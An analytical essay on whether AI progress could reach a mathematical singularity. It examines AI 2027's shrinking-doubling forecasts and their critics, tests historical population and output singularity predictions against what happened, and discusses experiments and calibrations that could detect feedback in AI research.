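Ord considers A ln A plausible in some circumstances. Progress follows this law if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to ln A, because they benefit a little from one another's work. He notes that Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, also preferred A ln A to the power law. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

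A short record is unlikely to distinguish a hyperbola from a double exponential. The earlier hyperbola's growth rate doubles over a six-year record, and its singularity comes six years after the record ends. A double exponential fitted to the same record typically differs from the hyperbola by about 1 per cent. With noise like METR's, separating the two at two standard errors would take more than 2,000 independent points. By the time the hyperbola becomes infinite, the double exponential has grown about half a million-fold.

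Even a perfect record could not show whether growth leads to a singularity, because the integral runs over all levels up to infinity and the record covers only some of them. A law could follow A^1.5 up to the last observed level and be proportional to A above it, in which case there would be no singularity. Another could have an elasticity below 1 throughout the record and still have a singularity later. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about f, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as limited evidence for one.

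### The time around the feedback loop

The equation dA/dt = f(A) also leaves out the delay before one improvement speeds up the next. Ord calls this delay the generation time, and models growth as a series of steps, each with its own gain and duration.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each generation adds A² to it. If a generation takes one year, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. A is finite at every date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², however, with the same starting value, A reaches infinity after one year.

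If generations get shorter, a singularity becomes possible even when each one adds only 1 to A. If the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a quarter and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and A reaches infinity. But the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the first hundred generations take about five years, the first ten thousand take almost ten, and the total has no limit.

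Ord proves that a singularity can occur in this model only if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without bound.

Doubling times can therefore be misleading. In the yearly example above, the average doubling time falls from 12 months in the first year to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months in the next four. An analyst who applied the date formula to the first three years would find that the growth rate had risen 2.8-fold in two years and would predict a singularity about 13 months later. No singularity occurs, because each generation still takes a year.

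Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI developers can bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system might rewrite the software around its own model within seconds, but such short loops improve only a small part of the whole. Designing better training methods takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. If the generation time has a minimum and each generation multiplies A by a constant factor, growth accelerates while the generations get shorter, then continues exponentially at a faster rate than before.

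Growth can be fast without a singularity. Ord points out that if progress ran ten times faster, with no change in the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### The shrinking doublings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, published with it, estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the forecast's two methods extrapolates METR's 80 per cent time horizon until it reaches a length the forecasters consider sufficient. They gave 45 per cent weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

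Let the first doubling take D months and each later one a fraction q of the time of its predecessor. The first n doublings take

D + Dq + Dq² + … + Dq^(n−1) = D(1 − q^n)/(1 − q)

months. If q is below 1, q^n shrinks to zero as n grows, so all the doublings, infinitely many of them, end after D/(1 − q) months. The next table starts from a horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of four months. A working year is 2,000 hours.

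| Doublings | Time horizon | Months at q = 1 | Months at q = 0.95 | Months at q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 256 hours | 40 | 32 | 26 |
| 20 | 130 working years | 80 | 51 | 35 |
| 30 | 130,000 working years | 120 | 63 | 38 |
| All | infinite | never | 80 | 40 |

This is the power-law equation in steps, with r about 1.15 at q = 0.9 and 1.07 at q = 0.95. The forecasters' median for D was 4.5 months, which gives a singularity after 45 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The full model also assumes that AI speeds up research, which brings the date forward.

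### Reasons for the shrinkage, and titotal's objections

The forecasters gave several reasons to expect faster doublings even without AI's help. Going from one-month to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one day to two. METR's data showed a recent speed-up. A system better than people at tasks of every length would also have an infinite time horizon, so the trend must bend upward at some point. They were unsure about this argument at the time, because METR's measure depends on a system's absolute success rate, which might keep falling as tasks get longer. They also argued that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them.

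In June 2025 the pseudonymous physicist titotal argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that these reasons did not justify such a curve. The argument about release delays supports the opposite conclusion, because if developers held earlier models longer before release, those models were finished earlier than their release dates suggest, and progress was slower than it looks. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed to remove that argument. Titotal also doubts that long tasks need few extra skills, since an amateur can complete a week-long project by following tutorials, but a year-long one takes experience. AI systems also have far fewer examples of long tasks to learn from. A recent speed-up is compatible with many other curves.

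titotal's most striking objection follows directly from D/(1 − q), which does not contain the present time horizon. Starting from a nanosecond instead of 15 minutes leaves the singularity on the same date. The original model also fixed the 10 per cent reduction without any allowance for uncertainty, though few of its numbers matter more. When titotal fitted the same kind of curve to METR's eleven data points, it implied an infinite horizon by 2030. Another curve with three parameters fitted about equally well and implied a horizon of a few months.

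### The reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from late 2025, answers the nanosecond objection by tying the doubling time to the horizon. Anyone who assumes a lower present horizon should also assume a longer present doubling time, which shifts the curve to the right. With q = 0.9, a horizon of 15 nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. The doubling time there would be about 16 years instead of 4.5 months, and the singularity would be some 160 years away. This is a good answer to the charge of absurdity, but the date still depends just as much on D and q.

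The reply accepts that the recent speed-up is weak evidence and relies mainly on two conceptual arguments. One is that doublings should get easier as the horizon grows. Long tasks draw heavily on a common set of skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes, while short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, and progress on closely related skills should come more suddenly.

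The other is the argument from an infinite horizon, which Kwa and colleagues had also made. The AI Futures Project defines the horizon relative to people, so an infinite horizon means only that a system succeeds often enough at tasks of any length that people can do. It gives the example of human coders running 100 times faster, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success and the coders could tell when one had worked, they would succeed about 87 per cent of the time.

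On this definition, a singularity in the time horizon need not involve feedback. Suppose that each system's success rate levels off for very long tasks, and that this level rises steadily from one system to the next. The 80 per cent horizon becomes infinite when the level passes 80 per cent, even though nothing else about progress has changed. Ord compares such cases to coordinate singularities in physics, which arise from the choice of measure. Similarly, the average time between a machine's failures goes to infinity when its reliability reaches 100 per cent. An infinite horizon would show only that a system performs reliably on the kind of tasks METR uses.

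The argument also doesn't show when doublings start to get faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, though it considers this unlikely. Lifland used his own coding experience to estimate how hard various extensions of the horizon would be. Comparing hours with weeks gave a q of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. If D = 4 months, the singularity comes after 57 months with the first value and after 13 months with the second. The data from METR's sixteen systems imply a q of about 0.96, but they provide little evidence about horizons of weeks or years, where Lifland expects most of the acceleration.

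titotal also found an error in how the model estimated the speed-up of research by AI. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code had research running 3.06 times as fast as it would without AI, when the forecasters had intended 1.87. Correcting this alone delayed the median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including some that another critic, Peter Johnson, had suggested, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029.

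### Later versions of the model

An update in May 2025 added uncertainty about the size of the reduction and allowed the shrinkage to begin only at longer horizons. titotal thought this delayed version was no better justified. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December, kept the shrinking doublings, with a median q of 0.92. With Lifland's median settings, it predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the older method gave January 2027 with the same type of curve.

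Most of this five-year delay came from assumptions other than q. About two years came from assuming that AI would have a smaller effect on research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because the older model had left out diminishing returns. Assuming slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did including the computing power that experiments need. Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon, accounted for the rest.

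The shape of the curve still matters a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, reports that replacing shrinking doubling times with a pure exponential delays his date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the exponential doubles every four months, as the recent trend suggests, the date is 2030. He prefers shrinking doubling times on theoretical grounds but doubts that the speed-up since 2024 is a sign of them. Progress on other benchmarks also sped up, including some that he would not expect to grow super-exponentially, and companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning in the same period, at a pace they cannot sustain.

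The AI Futures Project also revised its estimate of what happens after AI has taken over all AI research. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into little more than three times the length of the first. The project used its new model to estimate what would happen if the only further improvement were in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. With median settings, each doubling then takes 1.2 times as long as the last, so the total time has no finite limit. The ratio is below 1 in 38 per cent of the simulations and at or below the old value in 17 per cent. These shares mostly reflect the forecasters' judgment about the inputs, since nobody has yet observed research without people.

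## How earlier singularity forecasts turned out

Forecasters predicted dates for singularities long before AI, using records of population and output that span thousands of years. The best-known date has now passed, and several other forecasts are old enough to check.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. They assumed that the growth rate rises with a power of the population N, and least squares gave

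N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. In the power-law equation this is r = 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people. N becomes infinite at 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. The published margin was 5.5 years either way, and the curve typically missed the estimates by only 7 per cent.

The paper claims that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These figures only measure how close each prediction would have been to the date calculated from the full data, so they show that the fit was becoming more stable but don't show that the population was heading for infinity.

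One objection was that hunger or crowding would slow growth, as in the logistic curve that demographers preferred. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for fruit flies and bacteria, which compete for food, but replied that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can make life easier for its members. They said technology had kept up with population for a hundred generations, and they expected it to do so for at least three more. They predicted that our descendants would "be squeezed to death" rather than starve. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported this argument as an answer to people who trusted food technology to postpone the Malthusian limit.

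Birth rates limit population growth regardless of food supply. In whole countries they rarely exceed about 50 per thousand people a year, which would mean growth of about 5 per cent a year even if nobody died. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the years remaining until its singularity, so it passes 5 per cent in 2007, and the formula had to fail by about then, twenty years before the singularity it predicted.

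### When population left the curve

The next table compares the formula with actual population figures. The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates. Each growth rate is the yearly average over the following decade.

| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
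|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | – | – |

Population growth fell below the formula's prediction in the 1970s, but the population stayed above its predicted size until about 1995. Anyone who looked only at population size would have thought doomsday would come slightly early. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

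Warning signs appeared much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020). Suppose an analyst had applied the previous section's date formula every ten years, comparing growth in the latest decade with growth thirty years earlier. The 1960 calculation would have put the singularity at about 1985, the 1970 calculation at 2000 and the 1980 calculation at 2041. By 1990 the formula would have given no singularity date. A careful reader could therefore have suspected the failure by 1980 and been fairly sure of it by 1990.

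Kremer later ran a formal test for a break at 1970. He found little evidence of one when he weighted each period by its length, although an unweighted regression did show one. He still believed in the change because he knew its cause. Earlier slowdowns had followed wars and epidemics, but this one came with rising incomes.

World fertility fell from about 5.0 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.5 in the late 2010s, by United Nations figures. One common explanation is that modern technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that holding the population steady would mean halving the birth rate. They proposed a deliberate control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", but most of the fall in fertility happened without one.

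### Why more people might mean faster growth

The curve failed as a forecast, but the feedback behind it may still have been real for most of history. Kremer's model has two parts. One is that technology limits population. With a fixed amount of land, output is

Y = Ap^α

where A is technology, p is population and α is below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is then Ap^(α−1). If people multiply whenever income is above subsistence and die off whenever it is below, income stays at subsistence and population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α = 2/3, a one per cent improvement in technology eventually supports three per cent more people.

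The other part is that people produce ideas. An invention costs the same however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, technology grows at a rate cp, where c is research productivity per person. Together the two parts give

growth rate of population = cp / (1−α)

which is hyperbolic growth with r = 2. The acceleration survives a good deal of difficulty in finding ideas. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, growth is proportional to p^α, and r is still about 1.67. Kremer notes that his equation would give an infinite population at a finite date if rising incomes did not eventually reduce births.

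He tested the equation on 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each additional billion people (standard error 0.03), and the estimated growth at zero population was indistinguishable from zero. When he estimated the power of p from the data, he got 1.03 for the full record and 1.22 for the record up to 1960.

This regression can't rule out a trend that depends only on the date. Kremer reports that an exponential function of the year, with some time constants, can replace population as the explanation. He doubts that any obvious economic variable grew that way, but that argument doesn't come from the series itself.

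### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer therefore looked for populations that differed in size over the same period. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice caps raised the sea and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If growth depended only on the date, all of these regions should have advanced at a similar pace. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with more land should have advanced faster, because they started with more people.

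| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² in 1500 | Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, Australia had hunters and gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If area made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

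This comparison is better evidence of feedback than any fit to the world total, because a time trend common to all regions cannot explain it. But there are only five regions, and area could matter for other reasons, such as a larger landmass having more plants and animals to domesticate. The model also fits the numbers poorly. It puts the density of the Americas at less than a sixth of the estimate, and it needs feedback about six times as strong as in the regression to reach the Old World's density. Kremer suggests that the starting populations may be too low and the regions less unified than he assumed. Even if the model ranked the regions perfectly, that would show only that more people meant faster progress, which is compatible with an exponent r too low for a singularity.

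### A few exponential modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modelled economic history without a singularity. He used economist Brad De Long's estimates of world output, with different figures for early prehistory, and fitted a sum of four exponentials to two million years of data. The average error was 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The sum has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has three, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap in error.

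Hanson preferred a model with three growth modes and an adjustable speed of transition between them. In this model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. He then estimated that a fourth mode resembling the earlier ones would have a doubling time of about two weeks. In his final version, Hanson refers to a doubling time of days and a transition within the next century.

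So far the forecasts have predicted faster growth than has occurred. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the new mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, both before his revision of 2000. Growth was also expected to keep accelerating towards the 6.3-year doubling time, but by Roodman's figures output took 19 years to double after 2000. None of this refutes the idea of modes, because two earlier transitions are far too few to date a third.

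Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, returned to hyperbolic curves, adding oscillations that become more frequent as the singularity approaches. They put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and economic output, and interpreted that date as the centre of an abrupt change of regime. They interpreted the slowdown in population growth since about 1970 as the start of that change. The forecast is hard to test because both continued acceleration and an end to acceleration would be consistent with it.

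### Roodman's random histories

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, objects that most of these curves treat the ups and downs of history as errors around a fixed path. A plague or an early invention changes everything after it. In his model the growth rate of world output Y is, roughly,

sY^B + δ + random shock

where s sets the pace, B equals r − 1 and δ allows for decay. Because each shock changes the level from which growth continues, the model generates many possible histories and a probability distribution for the date of a singularity.

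Fitted to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gives B = 0.55 (standard error 0.05). The median predicted date for a singularity is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability of no singularity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. This near-certainty that a singularity will occur depends entirely on the model and the choice of data.

| Data | Median date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| World output since 10,000 BC | 2047 |
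| The same, with earlier prehistory added | 2041 |
| Earlier prehistory, and yearly data after 1950 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

Fitted to output per person, the model does much worse. Its median history explodes by 6600 BC.

Roodman tested the model by refitting it at each date using only earlier data, then comparing its predictions with what happened. If the model is right, actual outcomes should be scattered evenly across the ranges it predicts. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was near the top of the predicted range, at about the 95th percentile in 1820, because the industrial revolution was more sudden than the model predicted. The four observations since 1990 were low in the range because recent growth has been slower than predicted.

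The slow recent growth pushes the projected date back. Leaving the shocks aside, a hyperbola with B = 0.55 and a singularity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The actual doubling in 19 years works out to only 3.6 per cent a year. Starting from that rate, the same exponent puts the singularity around 2069. The 2047 curve also implies that output would rise by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, but it rose by roughly a fifth. Seven years that included a pandemic are a short test, but the shortfall continues the pattern Roodman had already found.

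Roodman takes the result as a sign that an economy that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable. In a variant where production uses up natural resources, the explosion turns into a collapse.

### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that the early data can support any of these curves. The growth rate may have risen smoothly with the size of the economy, or it may have jumped a few times, mainly with the arrival of farming and industry, and stayed roughly steady in between. Only smooth acceleration gives a reason to extend the curve to a singularity.

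Kremer's appendix includes an estimate of 86.5 million people in 4000 BC from the ecologist Edward Deevey and one of 7 million from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of Kremer's data. After that date, the growth rate falls to a sixth of its earlier level in Deevey's series, as one would expect after a jump, but rises more than eightfold in the other. Yet Kremer's regression gives almost the same slope for both, 0.522 and 0.524. The slope comes mainly from the last few centuries, so errors in the ancient data barely affect it, but it is also little evidence of whether ancient growth was smooth.

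Later sources add less independent information than you would expect from their number. Most of this research uses Angus Maddison's output estimates, and What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) points out that Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for the years before 1500. Estimates of early world output are also largely population multiplied by a subsistence income, which Roodman assumes was $400 a person in 10,000 BC. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor".

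Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. He argued that random errors in the population figures should hide his result, because an estimate that is too low makes the following growth look too fast. If McEvedy and Jones had any theory in mind, it was one of jumps followed by plateaus, so their guesses should not favour smooth acceleration. But in their series, population quadrupled between 1000 BC and AD 600 while its growth rate fell by about two-thirds. Kremer attributed such declines to noise and found a clear upward trend over longer periods.

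In his reply to Garfinkel, Roodman concedes that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to a verbal debate. He still sees a use for a full statistical model, because analysts who treat every departure from a curve as error can fit any curve, even the Manhattan skyline. He had also checked his own result by raising or lowering the early output figures, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The median forecast date moved only to 2043 or 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all point the same way, but it does not address Garfinkel's main point, because a gradual adjustment can't turn a smooth record into a series of jumps.

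Better data from recent centuries give some support to jumps. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages, and that these yearly increases became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. It finds no evidence that the increases grow with the level of productivity. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) adds that professional forecasts also follow this pattern. But productivity is output for given inputs, so total output could still accelerate if the inputs grew fast enough.

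### Checking the mechanism instead of the curve

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus asked what else should change if computers were about to set off explosive growth, and looked for those changes in mostly American data. In his model, whether growth becomes explosive depends on how easily information and computing can replace other goods and inputs. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* describes the feedback loop that results if machines can do nearly all human work. More capital produces more output, which pays for more capital, and a shortage of workers no longer slows the process.

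Such a loop would produce several signs before output exploded. Productivity growth should rise, capital's share of income should grow, and the capital stock should grow relative to output. Information technology should make up a growing share of that stock, and consumers should spend a growing share of their budgets on information goods as these get cheaper.

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, because most of his indicators did not point to one. Productivity growth had slowed. Capital's share of income had risen, but so gradually that any threshold was still about a century away. His data end before the current generation of AI systems, and national accounts would be slow to show a feedback loop that began inside a few companies.

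## Measurements that can separate feedback from trend

Kremer's isolated regions had different populations on the same date, so a common time trend could not explain why some advanced faster. AI research offers similar comparisons. People can also deliberately change the inputs to AI research and measure each step of the feedback loop, which is impossible for prehistoric invention.

### Shocks to inputs

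Suppose a company loses part of its research computing power for six months and then gets it back. A stays on its path throughout if progress depends only on the date, but falls behind if research needs the computing power. A gap between A and its earlier path shows only that an input matters, which few people dispute. Detecting feedback requires following that gap after the computing power returns.

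Once inputs return to their old path, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(E−1), where E is again the total elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A. If A is 10 per cent behind and E is 0.5, its growth rate is about 5 per cent higher than usual, so it catches up. If E is above 1, A grows more slowly than usual and falls further behind. If A normally triples every year, a small gap is multiplied by 3^(E−1) each year.

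| Total elasticity E | Gap when inputs recover | One year later | Three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.1 | 10% | 11% | 14% |

A widening gap would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration. A constant gap is ambiguous, because it also appears if the date determines A's percentage growth and the lost progress is never recovered.

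A shock has to be large to be visible in the ECI. In the calibration described below, a 10 per cent shortfall in algorithmic efficiency lowers the ECI by about 0.7 points, but a single system's score is uncertain by about three points. A three-point loss would require a 37 per cent shortfall.

The cause of the shock must also be unrelated to how well research was going. Local opposition to data centres might qualify. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects that developers cancelled for this reason in the first three months of 2026. But a company can rent capacity elsewhere or drop its least promising experiments first, and either response makes computing power look less important than it is. A cancelled project also removes capacity planned for later years, so its effect has no clear starting date. If the shock also delays releases, progress will appear to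 slow even if researchers make discoveries at the same pace.

### Companies and fields with different exposure

If AI speeds up research, progress should accelerate most where AI helps most. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than in designing new architectures, where checking takes many. Suppose growth in the first field rises from 1.0 to 1.6 a year after coding agents arrive, and growth in the second rises from 1.0 to 1.2. The difference between the two increases, 0.4, estimates the effect of greater exposure to AI. A trend common to both fields would raise their growth by the same amount, so it would not affect this difference.

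The estimate is too high if companies also move their best people and more computing power to the work that suits agents. It is too low if the less exposed field borrows discoveries from the more exposed one, as fields commonly do. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of residual connections, a component of the Transformer that owes much to work on computer vision.

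If feedback is driving growth, a company with stronger internal models should pull ahead of its rivals. But it could also pull ahead because it was already better at research, which may be why its models are stronger. Comparing companies is therefore more convincing if they were progressing at the same pace before one gained access to better AI.

Even a clean difference shows only that AI speeds up research in one field. There is feedback if progress in that field also makes AI a better researcher, and that feedback may be brief. If low-level code already runs at 50 per cent of its possible efficiency, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, AI can at most double its speed.

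### A false alarm in trading data

Records of individual events seem to offer a more direct test. If one discovery leads to others, discoveries should come in clusters. Researchers in finance look for this pattern in trades, using a model called a Hawkes process. In this model, trades arrive at a baseline rate μ, and each trade temporarily raises the rate of further trades. The branching ratio n is the average number of trades that one trade directly triggers. If n is below 1, the long-run rate is

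μ / (1 − n)

At n = 0.75, three-quarters of all trades are reactions to earlier ones. At n = 1 the process is critical, like an epidemic with a reproduction number of 1.

The usual way to estimate feedback from the variance of event counts assumes a Hawkes process with a constant baseline. The variance of counts over long enough windows is then 1/(1−n)² times the mean, where n is the share of events triggered by earlier ones. But the baseline may change. If trades never trigger one another, n is zero. If they also arrive at an average of 10 a minute in quiet hours and 30 a minute in equally long busy hours, the number of trades per minute has a mean of 20 and a variance of 120, six times the mean. An analyst who uses the formula gets n = 0.59 and wrongly concludes that most trades are reactions. With ten-minute windows, the variance is 51 times the mean, and the estimate rises to 0.86.

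In a 2015 study of high-frequency financial data, Vladimir Filimonov and Didier Sornette showed that shifts in the baseline, along with other calibration problems, can make a market look nearly critical when it is not.

An analyst can let the baseline vary, but a flexible baseline can also fit growth caused by slow feedback, so the analyst may still be unable to tell feedback from trend. In AI research, the changing baseline would be the growth in staff and computing power. A burst of papers or code changes is evidence of feedback only if someone has measured those inputs separately.

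### Random allocation of computing power, labour and AI

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing records has yielded most of what it can, and that experiments are now a better use of resources. Their estimates of the return to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all have ranges that include the threshold of 1.

For language models, they try two measures of research effort. Counting published papers gives a central estimate of the return above 1. The other measure combines OpenAI's spending on computing power, which grew at 1.3 a year, with its staff, which grew at 0.85. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, effort grew at about 1.15 a year and efficiency at about 1.1, so the return is slightly below 1. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate. But if AI multiplies only the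 labour while computing power stays fixed, their simplest model divides all these returns by three, putting them well below the threshold.

One proposed experiment gives researchers computing budgets of random size and compares how much progress they make. Because the budgets are random, any difference can't be due to successful teams attracting more resources. If progress depends only on the date and not on research effort, teams with large and small budgets should do equally well. If doubling all inputs raises a team's progress by 23 per cent, the elasticity λ is 0.3. Past growth gives only the ratio of λ to the drag from ideas getting harder to find, so measuring λ also determines the drag.

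That experiment measures the effect of effort. To test the loop, a company could randomly give some teams a stronger AI model than others. If there is feedback, the teams with the stronger model should make more progress, whereas a pure time trend predicts no difference. Suppose one ECI point raises output by 15 per cent and the output of similar teams typically varies by a factor of two. With models one point apart, the trial would need about 400 teams in each group to detect the effect four times out of five. With models five points apart, it would need only about 16 in each group, but it would measure the average effect across those five points and so could miss a recent increase.

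Trials with people have practical problems. METR's first randomised trial, in early 2025, found that experienced developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later trial, returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR (2026) considers this central estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers avoid the tasks where AI would help most, results from the remaining tasks understate its benefit. Other developers found it hard to report their time because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

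Results from small teams may also fail to carry over to a whole company. Two teams can make the same discovery, so doubling every team's resources may achieve less per team than doubling one team's. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale take the most computing power to find and validate. An experiment with small budgets could therefore find many improvements and miss the important ones. Ho and Whitfill accept that testing an innovation at the largest scale takes as much computing power as a leading training run, which few organisations can afford. They also accept that experimenters might still interpret the results with a flawed model.

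Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both doubled. Suppose the answers are 10, 20 and 60 per cent. If the two inputs had an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, doubling both would multiply progress by 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32. The managers' figure of 1.6 is much higher, so the inputs are complements. It also implies a λ of about 0.68. The answers would only be opinions, but they would be about quantities that the historical record barely constrains.

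### The calibration of September 2026

The remaining approach measures each link in the loop and multiplies the results. Cunningham and colleagues use three links, and self-sustaining acceleration requires

return to research × rise in effort per unit of capability × rise in capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first link at 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year.

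For the third link, they define capability as the exponential of the ECI, so that a percentage change in capability corresponds to a change in ECI points. They compare ECI scores with training computing power across models and find a slope of about 6.5, so 1 per cent more computing power goes with 0.065 more points, and ten times as much goes with about 15 more. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as an equal increase in computing power.

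This leaves the second link, the proportional rise in research effort from one more ECI point, for which they have almost no direct evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be:

1 / (1 × 6.5) = 0.154, or about 15 per cent per point

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. On this calibration, Anthropic would have crossed the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

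To estimate the actual figure, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the first coding agent from Anthropic in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They take the benefit of AI at that time as roughly zero. For the later date they use the fourfold uplift from the poll of Anthropic's research staff. Spread over 16 points, this gives

ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point

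This is below the threshold.

### How much the threshold depends on its inputs

The threshold varies considerably depending on which published estimate of efficiency growth is used. The assumed tripling of efficiency comes from a study of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts progress across all stages at around tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Cunningham and colleagues cite the tenfold figure but do not use it in their calibration.

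| Assumption changed | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 15% |
| Efficiency doubles every year | 0.6 | 24% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold every year | 2.1 | 7% |
| Efficiency grows fiftyfold every year | 3.6 | 4% |
| Research effort grows at 1.5 a year instead of 1.1 | 0.7 | 21% |

With tenfold progress, the estimated 9 per cent exceeds the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. Faster growth in research effort has the opposite effect. The 1.5 in the last row comes from the earlier example that counts AI work as part of research effort.

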